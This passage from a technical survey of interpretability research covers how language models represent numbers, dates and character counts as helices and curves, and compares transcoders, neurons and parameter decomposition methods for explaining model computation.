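a · c + Σ_T [cos(2πa/T) p_T + sin(2πa/T) q_T]

where c, p_T and q_T are fixed vectors and T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each T adds a circle that repeats after T numbers. For example, 7 and 37 share a point on the circle with T = 10, which represents the last digit. The term a · c stretches the circles out into a generalised helix.

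To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with one calculated for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's logit at the best layer.

| Replacement | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| The actual activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
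| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix outperformed both alternatives of the same size. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit every arrangement. But principal components did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving simple equations, which suggests that the helix leaves out something those tasks need.

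Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models use the Clock to add. In GPT-J, attention heads copy both helices to the last position, MLP layers 14–18 construct a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into the answer. But they could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, which the original study of modular addition had not isolated either. So their evidence is much stronger for the calculation's inputs and outputs than for the calculation itself.

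*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows that it would be misleading to infer Llama 3.1 8B's algorithm from its circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than rotating the circle. Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model output "February". Copying in the other direction made it output 14 (or sometimes 114), never a month. At the last position, the model combines the two inputs in layer 18, but probes found no clear circle for the resulting month before layers 22–25.

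The model represents the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Layer 18's contribution depends mostly on 28 neurons. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the activation. In the calendar problems, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the month, day or hour and the other mainly from the number to be added. The formula for cos(a + b) requires products of this kind.

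Each group of neurons writes to the circle that shares its period, and together the circles identify the sum. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing them shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers. An algorithm that adds angles never carries a 1, which may be why a carry variable was so hard to find in the same model.

### Counting characters

Models also need to keep count of characters when they write text with a fixed line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt given to Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the current line is 42 characters long and the limit is about 50. "Tin" fits on the line but "aluminum" does not, so the model has to start a new line before writing it. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out their lengths.

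A linear probe recovers the number of characters in the line with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the model's representation of the count does not lie along a single direction. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

The curve makes it easier to pick out particular counts. On a straight line, a neuron with a single threshold can detect counts above 42, but not 42 alone. On a curve, it can respond most strongly to one stretch, as the Thursday probe did on the circle. Giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension would also work but would use far more dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the curve as a compromise between a straight line and one dimension per count.

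Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing its contents with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

To find out how much space is left, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose QK circuits rotate one curve relative to the other. A circle shows why this works. If the query is at angle a and the key at angle b, their dot product is

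cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b)

which is largest when the angles are equal. If W_QK first rotates one of them by a fixed angle, the score is largest when the two differ by that angle. A head can therefore detect that the line is a certain number of characters from its limit, and several heads with different offsets give a more precise estimate. The products that a linear map could not supply come from the multiplication of queries and keys.

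In the last step, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe the curve with ten features from a sparse dictionary, each of which responds to a range of counts. Two or three are active at a time, and the ten together reconstruct the curve closely. So we can still describe the stored count as a sum of directions. The disadvantage is that a simple operation, such as rotating a curve, becomes many interactions between features. But the geometric description is straightforward only if researchers already know which quantity to look for.

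### Circles that come from the data

A model's features may also form a circle when no calculation requires one. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. The encoder gives each word one fixed direction, so every feature is one-dimensional by design. With 1,000 dimensions available, the directions for the twelve months still formed a circle along their two main axes of variation.

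The reason is that the months are correlated. January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. In a table of these frequencies, each row is then the row above shifted by one place, and the basic patterns in such a table are waves. If the frequencies fall off smoothly with distance, the two strongest patterns, apart from the overall average, assign to month number i the values

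cos(30° · i) and sin(30° · i)

which are the coordinates of a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that this kind of symmetry determines the geometry of word embeddings, and report that the predictions also match large language models. The geometry persisted even when they removed every sentence in which two months occur together. They explain this by a hidden variable that controls the statistics. For months, this could be the time of year, which also affects how often each month occurs with other words.

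A compressed network benefits from this arrangement because correlated features with similar directions reinforce each other, as in the earlier example of "Christmas" and "December". Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition because a linear decoder can still recover the features even though their directions overlap. For the months, the decoder achieved an R² of 0.98. When they gave the network more dimensions, the months' directions became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

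So the circle of months can consist of twelve one-dimensional features with overlapping directions. Not every circle has this origin. In the modular addition experiment, each pair of numbers appeared only once, so the inputs were not correlated. Prieto and colleagues argue that the circle appeared there because the network needs the sines and cosines to calculate. They suggest distinguishing the two cases by checking whether an arrangement matches how often the features occur together, but both explanations may apply to months in a language model.

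### Seven days or a continuous ring

If a single circular feature represented the days of the week, we might expect the points between Monday and Tuesday to be meaningful too. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but interpreted them differently. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore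 seems to store the time of day mostly in a separate direction.

Moving the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 changed the output little near each day and quickly between days. When a prompt expressed uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's radius instead of around the circle to the other day.

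We would expect this if each day had its own direction and the activation's length along it showed how strongly the text indicates that day. Seven overlapping one-dimensional features would then describe the week better than a continuous ring. But part of the stepwise pattern came from the logits for the names of the days, and low sensitivity may not reliably identify the values a model normally uses. Days are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to colours or other continuous quantities.

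### Codes based on magnitude

Every curve described so far lies in a small subspace, and researchers can change the feature by replacing the values in that subspace. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code in which features do not have separate subspaces. They studied gated recurrent networks, not transformers. These networks read one token at a time and store everything they remember in a single vector, called the state. The networks read up to nine random tokens and then had to repeat them.

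The smallest networks gave each token a vector and scaled it by a factor that depended on the token's position. If the factor is 1 for the first position and 0.5 for the second, the reading along the vector for the token A is as follows:

| Positions that hold A | Reading |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Second only | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 |
| Both | 1.5 |

To detect whether the second token is A, a probe has to separate readings of 0.5 and 1.5 from readings of 0 and 1, which no single threshold can do. A nonlinear decoder can subtract 1 from any reading of at least 1, then check whether 0.5 remains. Csordás and colleagues compare this code to an onion because a decoder has to peel off one layer at a time.

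They tested three ways of changing tokens in the stored sequence. The first swapped subspaces between runs, using one subspace for each position. The second did the same with one subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both scaled for the position. The table gives the share of successful changes.

| Size of state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scaled token vectors |
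|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Larger networks apparently use a separate subspace for each position when they have enough room. The scaled vectors also worked in those networks, so their success in a network does not show that it relies on magnitude alone.

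The small networks are a stronger counterexample than the circles, because a direction in them does not determine which feature it represents. But adding and subtracting vectors was enough to edit the sequence, which suggests that the state is approximately a sum of feature vectors. The vectors for "A is first" and "A is second" are parallel, so the features are linearly represented in the sense of Garg and colleagues but not linearly accessible.

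Transformers have less need for such a code because they keep a separate activation for each token and can access earlier ones through attention. Normalisation would also remove differences in the overall length of an activation, though not in the relative sizes of its layers. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes only one code of this type, the one in these recurrent networks.

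## Other candidate units: transcoder features, neurons and components of the weights

Directions, planes and curves describe what an activation contains. Researchers have proposed other units to explain how a model computes one activation from the previous one, but each leaves out a different part of the computation.

| Unit | What counts as one part | How researchers find it | What it leaves unexplained |
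|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature | A direction in an activation | They train a sparse dictionary to rebuild the activation | How the model computes the feature |
| Transcoder feature | A direction to read and one or more to write | They train a sparse substitute for the MLP layers | Attention weights, reconstruction errors, and whether the model computes its output the same way |
| Neuron | A column of W_in and a row of W_out | The model already contains it | Why one neuron may respond to unrelated inputs |
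| Parameter component | A simple piece of the weights | They split the weights so that each input needs few pieces | How the pieces combine inside the nonlinear steps |

### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder computes a value for each feature in its dictionary, then adds up the features' directions:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the encoder vectors eᵢ and the decoder vectors dᵢ so that x̂ is close to the activation x while few of the values fᵢ are above zero. The encoder vectors act as probe vectors and the decoder vectors as feature vectors. The dictionary can contain far more features than the activation has dimensions, as superposition requires. But an autoencoder only rebuilds its own input, so although one autoencoder can find the features before an MLP layer and another can find the features after it, neither contains the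 rule that turns the first set into the second.

A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to reproduce the output of the MLP layer. Each feature works like an extra neuron that reads along eᵢ, applies a threshold and writes along dᵢ. The dot product of one feature's decoder vector with a later feature's encoder vector measures how strongly the first directly affects the second.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes the circuits much simpler, since one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. They trained these transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Around a hundred features are active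 at each token.

They then replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the transcoder and left the attention layers unchanged. This replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

### Tracing a single prompt

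A substitute that agrees with the model half the time is too inaccurate to explain individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add the transcoder's error back as a constant at every layer and token, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the added constants make up for whatever the transcoder missed.

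The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds of the features. The researchers can therefore draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible output tokens. The connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s, t)

where aₛ is the value of feature s and w(s, t) adds up all the linear paths between the two, including those through the frozen attention heads. The incoming connections of a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

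For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% probability. One path in its graph starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of several sports. Another starts at the name and leads to features about basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing either path's features had a large effect on the answer but a smaller effect on the other path's features, as we would expect from parallel paths. The two paths resemble the two terms of the affine maps for factual relations.

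In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, some features compute the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model's answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

The graph also contains "lookup" features, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why features like this have to exist. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers x and y has a value of the form p(x) + q(y). Suppose that it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Since

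[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

and the left side is positive, at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

Neurons in a gated MLP layer, like those in Llama, do not have this limitation because they multiply two readings. For whole numbers, the product

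ReLU(5.5 − x − y) · (x + y − 4.5)

is positive only if x + y is 5. A transcoder for such a layer might therefore need lookup features that the layer itself does not. More generally, the steps in an attribution graph depend partly on what the substitute is able to compute.

### When the substitute computes something else

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs and still use a different method. Take the earlier example, in which a judgement is negative if exactly one of two features, "not" and a negative adjective, is present. Suppose that an MLP layer computes this as

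ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Both neurons are active for "not bad", one for "bad", one for "not good" and none for "good". A transcoder could instead learn one feature for "bad" and one for "not good", which would give the same four outputs with at most one feature active at a time. Because training rewards sparsity, it would favour this transcoder even though it computes the outputs differently from the layer.

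Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute may use different mechanisms from the original model, and they checked their graphs by changing features in the original. The effects mostly matched the graphs. However, they kept the attention weights fixed, so these experiments could not reveal effects on where the model attends.

Freezing the attention weights also means that the graphs cannot show why a head attended to a position, a gap that Kamath and colleagues later addressed. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects attention. The graphs also cannot trace a path back beyond an error node, because error nodes have no incoming connections.

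The graphs are also hard to read. Removing the least important nodes makes a graph about ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. To summarise a graph, the researchers group related features by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

According to Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have jointly replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

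### Neurons

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a task that Hanna and colleagues (2023) had already studied neuron by neuron. GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They had found MLP neurons that together lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which reached a token accuracy of 59%. Relevant features could be found without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but they gave a less tidy picture than the neurons. The feature with the most influence on one of the likely answers promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the answer only if the starting year ended in 11. A third influential feature promoted small numbers, although the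 task calls for larger ones. A fourth promoted even years when the starting year was odd. In ordinary text, this feature responds just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons".

The comparison is not quite fair to the transcoder. Goodfire selected the transcoder's features with a single prompt, so some of them may matter only for 1711, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. Still, the comparison raises the question of how much a learned dictionary improves on the parts the model already has.

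In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that neurons are better units than most researchers have assumed. They report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. On questions where the model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons corresponded to single steps, such as finding the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

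This fits the evidence from calendar arithmetic, where 28 neurons accounted for most of one layer's contribution to the task in Llama 3.1 8B. It also weakens a practical argument for transcoders, since researchers can use neurons without training a substitute or adding an error term. Ameisen and colleagues note that their method also gives useful results with neurons instead of transcoder features.

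But a circuit can contain few neurons even if each has several meanings. One neuron might help find the state in this task and do something unrelated in a text about cooking. A small circuit explains one behaviour, but a description that holds in every context would also have to cover each neuron's other roles.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues call their method, which found the attention behaviours described earlier, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Each of its subcomponents, or pieces, is a matrix of rank one that reads the activation along one direction v and writes along one direction u, so a weight matrix W turns the activation x into

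(v₁ · x) u₁ + (v₂ · x) u₂ + (v₃ · x) u₃ + … + remainder

The matrix W can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows superposition. The pieces and the remainder, which training keeps small, add up to exactly W. Pieces from different matrices can be grouped into larger parameter components, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped them because the single pieces were usually clear enough.

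Any matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. VPD looks for a split in which each token needs few pieces and the model works without the others. A second network, the causal-importance function, reads the model's activations and gives every piece at every token a number g between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 has to stay fully switched on. If g = 0, we should be able to switch the piece off, or partly off, without changing the output. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

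m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is 1 whatever r is, but if g is 0, m equals r.

During training, a minimality loss adds up the values of g, each raised to a power p, which pushes them towards zero. Two reconstruction losses penalise any difference between the output with the modified weights and the original output. One uses random values of r, and the other uses the values that an adversary finds by gradient ascent to change the output most. The causal-importance function therefore cannot mark a piece as unimportant just because the model works when all the unimportant pieces are off together. An additional penalty applies to pieces that are important on many tokens, to separate unrelated jobs that would otherwise share a piece.

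### Why any combination has to work

A small example shows why this requirement is so strict. Suppose that a matrix copies a two-dimensional activation unchanged, and that only three activations ever occur:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We could split the matrix into two pieces, one for each coordinate. A then needs one piece, while B and C need both. We could instead make one piece for each activation, which reads and writes along that activation. Each activation then needs only its own piece, so this split looks sparser. The three pieces add up to 1.5 times the original matrix, which leaves a remainder of −0.5 times the original. The output for A is as follows.

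| What is switched on | Output for A |
|---|---|
| All three pieces and the remainder | (1, 0) |
| A's piece alone | (1, 0) |
| A's and B's pieces | (1.25, −0.43) |
| All three pieces without the remainder | (1.5, 0) |

If we tested only the first two cases, we would accept the split, but the other two show that it is a lookup table that happens to fit the data. The pieces for the two coordinates pass every test, because the piece for the second coordinate adds nothing when the input is A.

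Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same failure in autoencoders and transcoders, where researchers call it feature splitting. As the dictionary grows, a general feature breaks up into narrower ones. When they gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

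### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 attention and MLP matrices of their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 pieces and left the embedding and unembedding matrices whole. About 10,000 of the pieces were used, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token.

The table shows how well the pieces work without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training the original model had completed when its loss equalled that of the pieces alone.

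| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others partly on at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Running the model on 2% of its pieces raises the loss by only 0.23. But near the end of training, even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of training, so the pieces that VPD marks as unimportant evidently still contribute to the model's predictions.

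The adversary also exposes this. After it searched for 20 steps for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original ones (0 would mean no difference). The divergence rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues call this "not at all robust" at that level. They don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up many tiny, accidental effects that would never line up in practice, but they cannot say how much robustness is enough.

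Testing a circuit only with everything else switched off can be misleading, as an example with brackets shows. After an opening angle bracket and "u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. With everything else switched off, 14 pieces are enough to predict the bracket, but this small circuit fails completely when an adversary can switch other pieces back on. A larger circuit, found with the adversary, included pieces that write the output of the second attention layer. Removing those pieces from the larger circuit made no difference as long as everything outside it stayed off, but removing them from the full model lowered the probability to 0.015. Researchers who look for the smallest set of pieces that reproduces an answer may therefore miss pieces that the model relies on.

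### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with either VPD's important pieces or the active features of a transcoder. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoder did, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or the parameters in those parts.

However, they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its overall lead. When the transcoders read the original activations, one set raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each read activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

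Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on the final output partly learn to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating the layers. VPD's components are less able to do this because they always run inside the original architecture. VPD is therefore the better guide to the model's own mechanism here, even where a transcoder predicts the output more accurately.

VPD is less consistent across random seeds than transcoders trained to match each layer. The average cosine similarity between each write direction and its closest match from another run was 0.48 for VPD and 0.81 for the transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network might have several equally faithful decompositions. If it does, we should be careful about calling any one set of pieces the model's real parts.

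### Editing a piece by hand

If part of a model has a clear role, we should be able to predict what happens when we change it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They couldn't just make it predict "o" after every colon, because colons occur in many other contexts.

In the third layer's W_out, they found six pieces that are mainly active on the first character of an emoticon. They picked one and replaced its write vector u with

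−α · u_o / |u_o|

where u_o is the unembedding vector of "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because v · x is negative when this piece is active, so the two signs cancel and the logit of "o" rises.

The edit worked but had some effect on other text. For comparison, the researchers trained small changes to the same matrix with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding tokens less than the manual edit but was no better on text in general. With 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit on both. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the task because the model had a few pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

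The experiment is good evidence about what the piece reads, because "o" would also have appeared after ordinary colons if v had responded to them equally strongly. As with editing facts, it is much weaker evidence about how the model produced its original answer, because the edit discarded the vector that the piece previously wrote.

### What the pieces leave unexplained

Identifying the important pieces doesn't tell us what algorithm they carry out. Like Ameisen and colleagues, Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt. They stress that we could not calculate the model's output from such a graph. To do that, we would need to know how the pieces combine at each neuron's activation function, where the effect of one piece depends on what the others contribute. Bushnaq and colleagues have made only a preliminary study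 of these interactions.

VPD also selects for rank-one pieces that matter on few tokens, on the assumption that such pieces are simple. But a short list of weights is not necessarily a short description of what they compute. Bushnaq and colleagues call both criteria stand-ins for a proper measure of computational simplicity, which nobody has found.

The preference for pieces that matter on few tokens could be a problem if the most interesting mechanisms are active on nearly every token. VPD can find such mechanisms, since the pieces that direct attention to recent tokens matter on over 96% of tokens. But two mechanisms in the same layer that are both active on almost every token would be hard to separate, because the data contain few examples of one without the other.

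Another problem is the size of the causal-importance function. Its published dimensions imply more than 400 million parameters, several times as many as the model it analyses. VPD identifies which pieces matter at each token but, like Golden's matrix A(x), doesn't explain why those pieces were selected. For VPD, the reasons are inside this second large network. The adversary at least limits how much of the model's work this network can do by switching pieces on and off.

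The method has been tested in full only on a very small model, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect new problems at larger scales.

### Interference between clear features

Even with a perfect set of features, we might be unable to read the computation from the weights between them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers studied this problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with transcoder features and calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every feature and output token, as well as the weights that determine attention. This produced about 331 million "virtual weights", because every pair gets its own weight. For example, 5,120 possible inputs (tokens and positions) and 4,096 output tokens give about 21 million pairs, although the model connects them through a 256-dimensional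 residual stream.

The pentagon from the discussion of superposition illustrates the problem. Suppose that a model has to repeat one of five tokens, represents them as the five corners of a pentagon, and uses the same directions, multiplied by 10, as unembedding vectors. There are 25 virtual weights. The task requires only the five that connect each token to itself, which have the value 10. Of the others, ten are about 3.1 and ten about −8.1, and they exist only because five directions have to share two dimensions. Someone who looked for the weights largest in magnitude would mistake the −8.1s for an important part of the algorithm.

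To find out which weights matter, the researchers measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove it, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. Its effectiveness is roughly how much it changes the output, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · average over the data of Var(a)

Here a lists the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance counts each token in proportion to the probability the model gives it. If a weight affects just one token, the variance is a²p(1 − p), where a is the contribution to that token's logit and p is the token's probability. This is tiny when the model gives the token almost no probability. In the pentagon, the weights of −8.1 affect only such tokens, so the weights of 3.1 are about 10,000 times as effective. The weights of 3.1 are also harmful, because they raise the logits of the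 wrong tokens.

The trained model has weights like these too. It correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", with "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model override this weight, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

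Large weights were sometimes helpful. The strongest connections of a feature for Chinese text led to parts of Chinese characters. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic tokens. Another feature responded to line breaks, yet its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text. Other inputs, which arrived through attention, almost cancelled these, so together they amounted to a nearly constant bias.

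Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of original parameters. Even among the most effective weights, the helpful ones outnumber the original parameters. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would need fewer connections.

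The problem also occurs in larger models. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games were to apparently unrelated features. The list made more sense after they accounted for how often the features are active together. So to work out the algorithm, we need to know which features occur together in actual text, as well as the directions and the exact weights between them.

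### Describing pieces of the weights by their features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations to decide how to split the weights. Many sets of pieces produce the same matrix, and the matrix alone does not determine which set corresponds to steps the model carries out. The activations add that information because they contain what a piece can read and what it has written.

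Ideally, we could link pieces to features through interventions. If switching off a piece lowers a later feature's activation, the piece writes that feature. If removing an earlier feature makes the model stop using a piece, the piece reads that feature. A good decomposition would link each piece to only a few features. But with 36,864 pieces and as many features, we would have to test about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step.

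Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) avoids this by pairing each piece with one feature from the start. A sparse encoder computes the features of an activation, and piece c is switched on only if feature c is active. Training mainly aims to make the features rebuild the activation and the active pieces rebuild the output of the weight matrix. Because the second goal applies directly to the matrix, the training signal, unlike in VPD, does not have to pass back through all the later layers.

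Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of ASPD. A transcoder uses the same vector to determine whether a feature is active and to read from the input. ASPD separates the two, so a piece can become active in response to one feature and read along a different direction. Explaining a model by its activations and explaining it by its weights are therefore less distinct than the names of the methods suggest.

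ASPD was tested on one weight matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. Coherence was measured by asking a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four on which a piece is active and one that belongs to another piece. In Gemma, the language model succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD's pieces and 20% for VPD's, the rate expected from guessing. VPD's pieces were also much more redundant. The average overlap between the tokens that activate two pieces was 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

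VPD's chance-level score suggests that it did not train properly in this setting, since its pieces did about as well as transcoder features on a similar test in the small model. Adding ASPD's local training goal to VPD improved its results, though they remained worse than ASPD's. These results support the claim that VPD is hard to scale, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of its pieces when training succeeds.

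Cao and colleagues also trained ASPD without the losses that make VPD's pieces add up to the original weights and keep the model working under any combination of ablations, because these losses had mixed or negative effects in their tests. The losses were part of the reason to trust VPD's pieces. Without them, ASPD's training doesn't directly rule out a lookup table like the one with a piece for each activation.

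To find circuits, Cao and colleagues score each pair of pieces by multiplying two quantities: the dot product of the earlier piece's write direction with the later piece's read direction, and the earlier piece's average contribution on tokens where the later one is active. A pair that never acts together therefore scores zero, even if its directions line up, which removes one source of interference weights. In the circuit for indirect object identification, which researchers had already mapped head by head, the method connected pieces that detect a repeated name to a later piece that helps stop the model from giving that name as the answer. Researchers can use features to identify what each piece reads and writes, and the pieces to find which weights turn one feature into another.

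## Tests on which the accounts give different predictions

Both accounts allow a model to store features as directions, so finding another direction can't show which is right. They differ on how the model gets from the activation to the prediction. If a list of directions with fixed effects explains what a model does, it should be possible to replace the nonlinear steps with simple linear ones. If the operations themselves matter, such replacements should fail. Adversarial ablation and weight edits check one proposed set of parts, while the following tests compare the two accounts.

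### Replacing a layer with an affine map

The most direct test is to replace a layer with the affine map that best imitates it and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, first measured how closely such maps fit the layers of GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. They collected the activations before a layer (X) and after it (Y), subtracted the averages, scaled each set to a total length of 1, and computed

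linearity score = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries. The scores were close to 1, up to about 0.99.

The residual connection accounts for much of this. Each layer adds an update to its input, so Y resembles X even if the update is highly nonlinear. Suppose that the update is a tenth as long as the input and that no linear map can predict any of it. The map that simply copies X then leaves an error of 0.01 out of a total of 1.01, which gives a score of

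1 − 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.99

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each layer's update was small compared with the residual stream, and that the linearity score fell considerably when they subtracted each layer's input from its output. In some layers of OPT 1.3B, the linear map also made very large errors on a few tokens, and these don't show up in an average over all tokens.

They then removed the most linear layers or replaced them with linear maps trained to imitate them. The maps did less damage than removal. This comparison matters because a layer that contributes little is easy to replace with almost anything. A useful measure is

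share recovered = (loss without the layer − loss with the map) / (loss without the layer − original loss)

If removing a layer raises the loss by 0.50 and replacing it with the linear map raises the loss by 0.10, the map recovers 80% of what the layer contributed. A random-weight control would also show how much of the linearity score comes from the architecture alone. Since the researchers replaced only the most linear layers, we can infer little about the others from their results.

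During pretraining, the linearity of the full stream gradually fell on average. Fine-tuning raised the linearity of the updates in all 28 combinations of model and task, though sometimes by less than 0.01. This may be because a narrow task needs fewer of the model's nonlinear operations, but the experiment did not test this.

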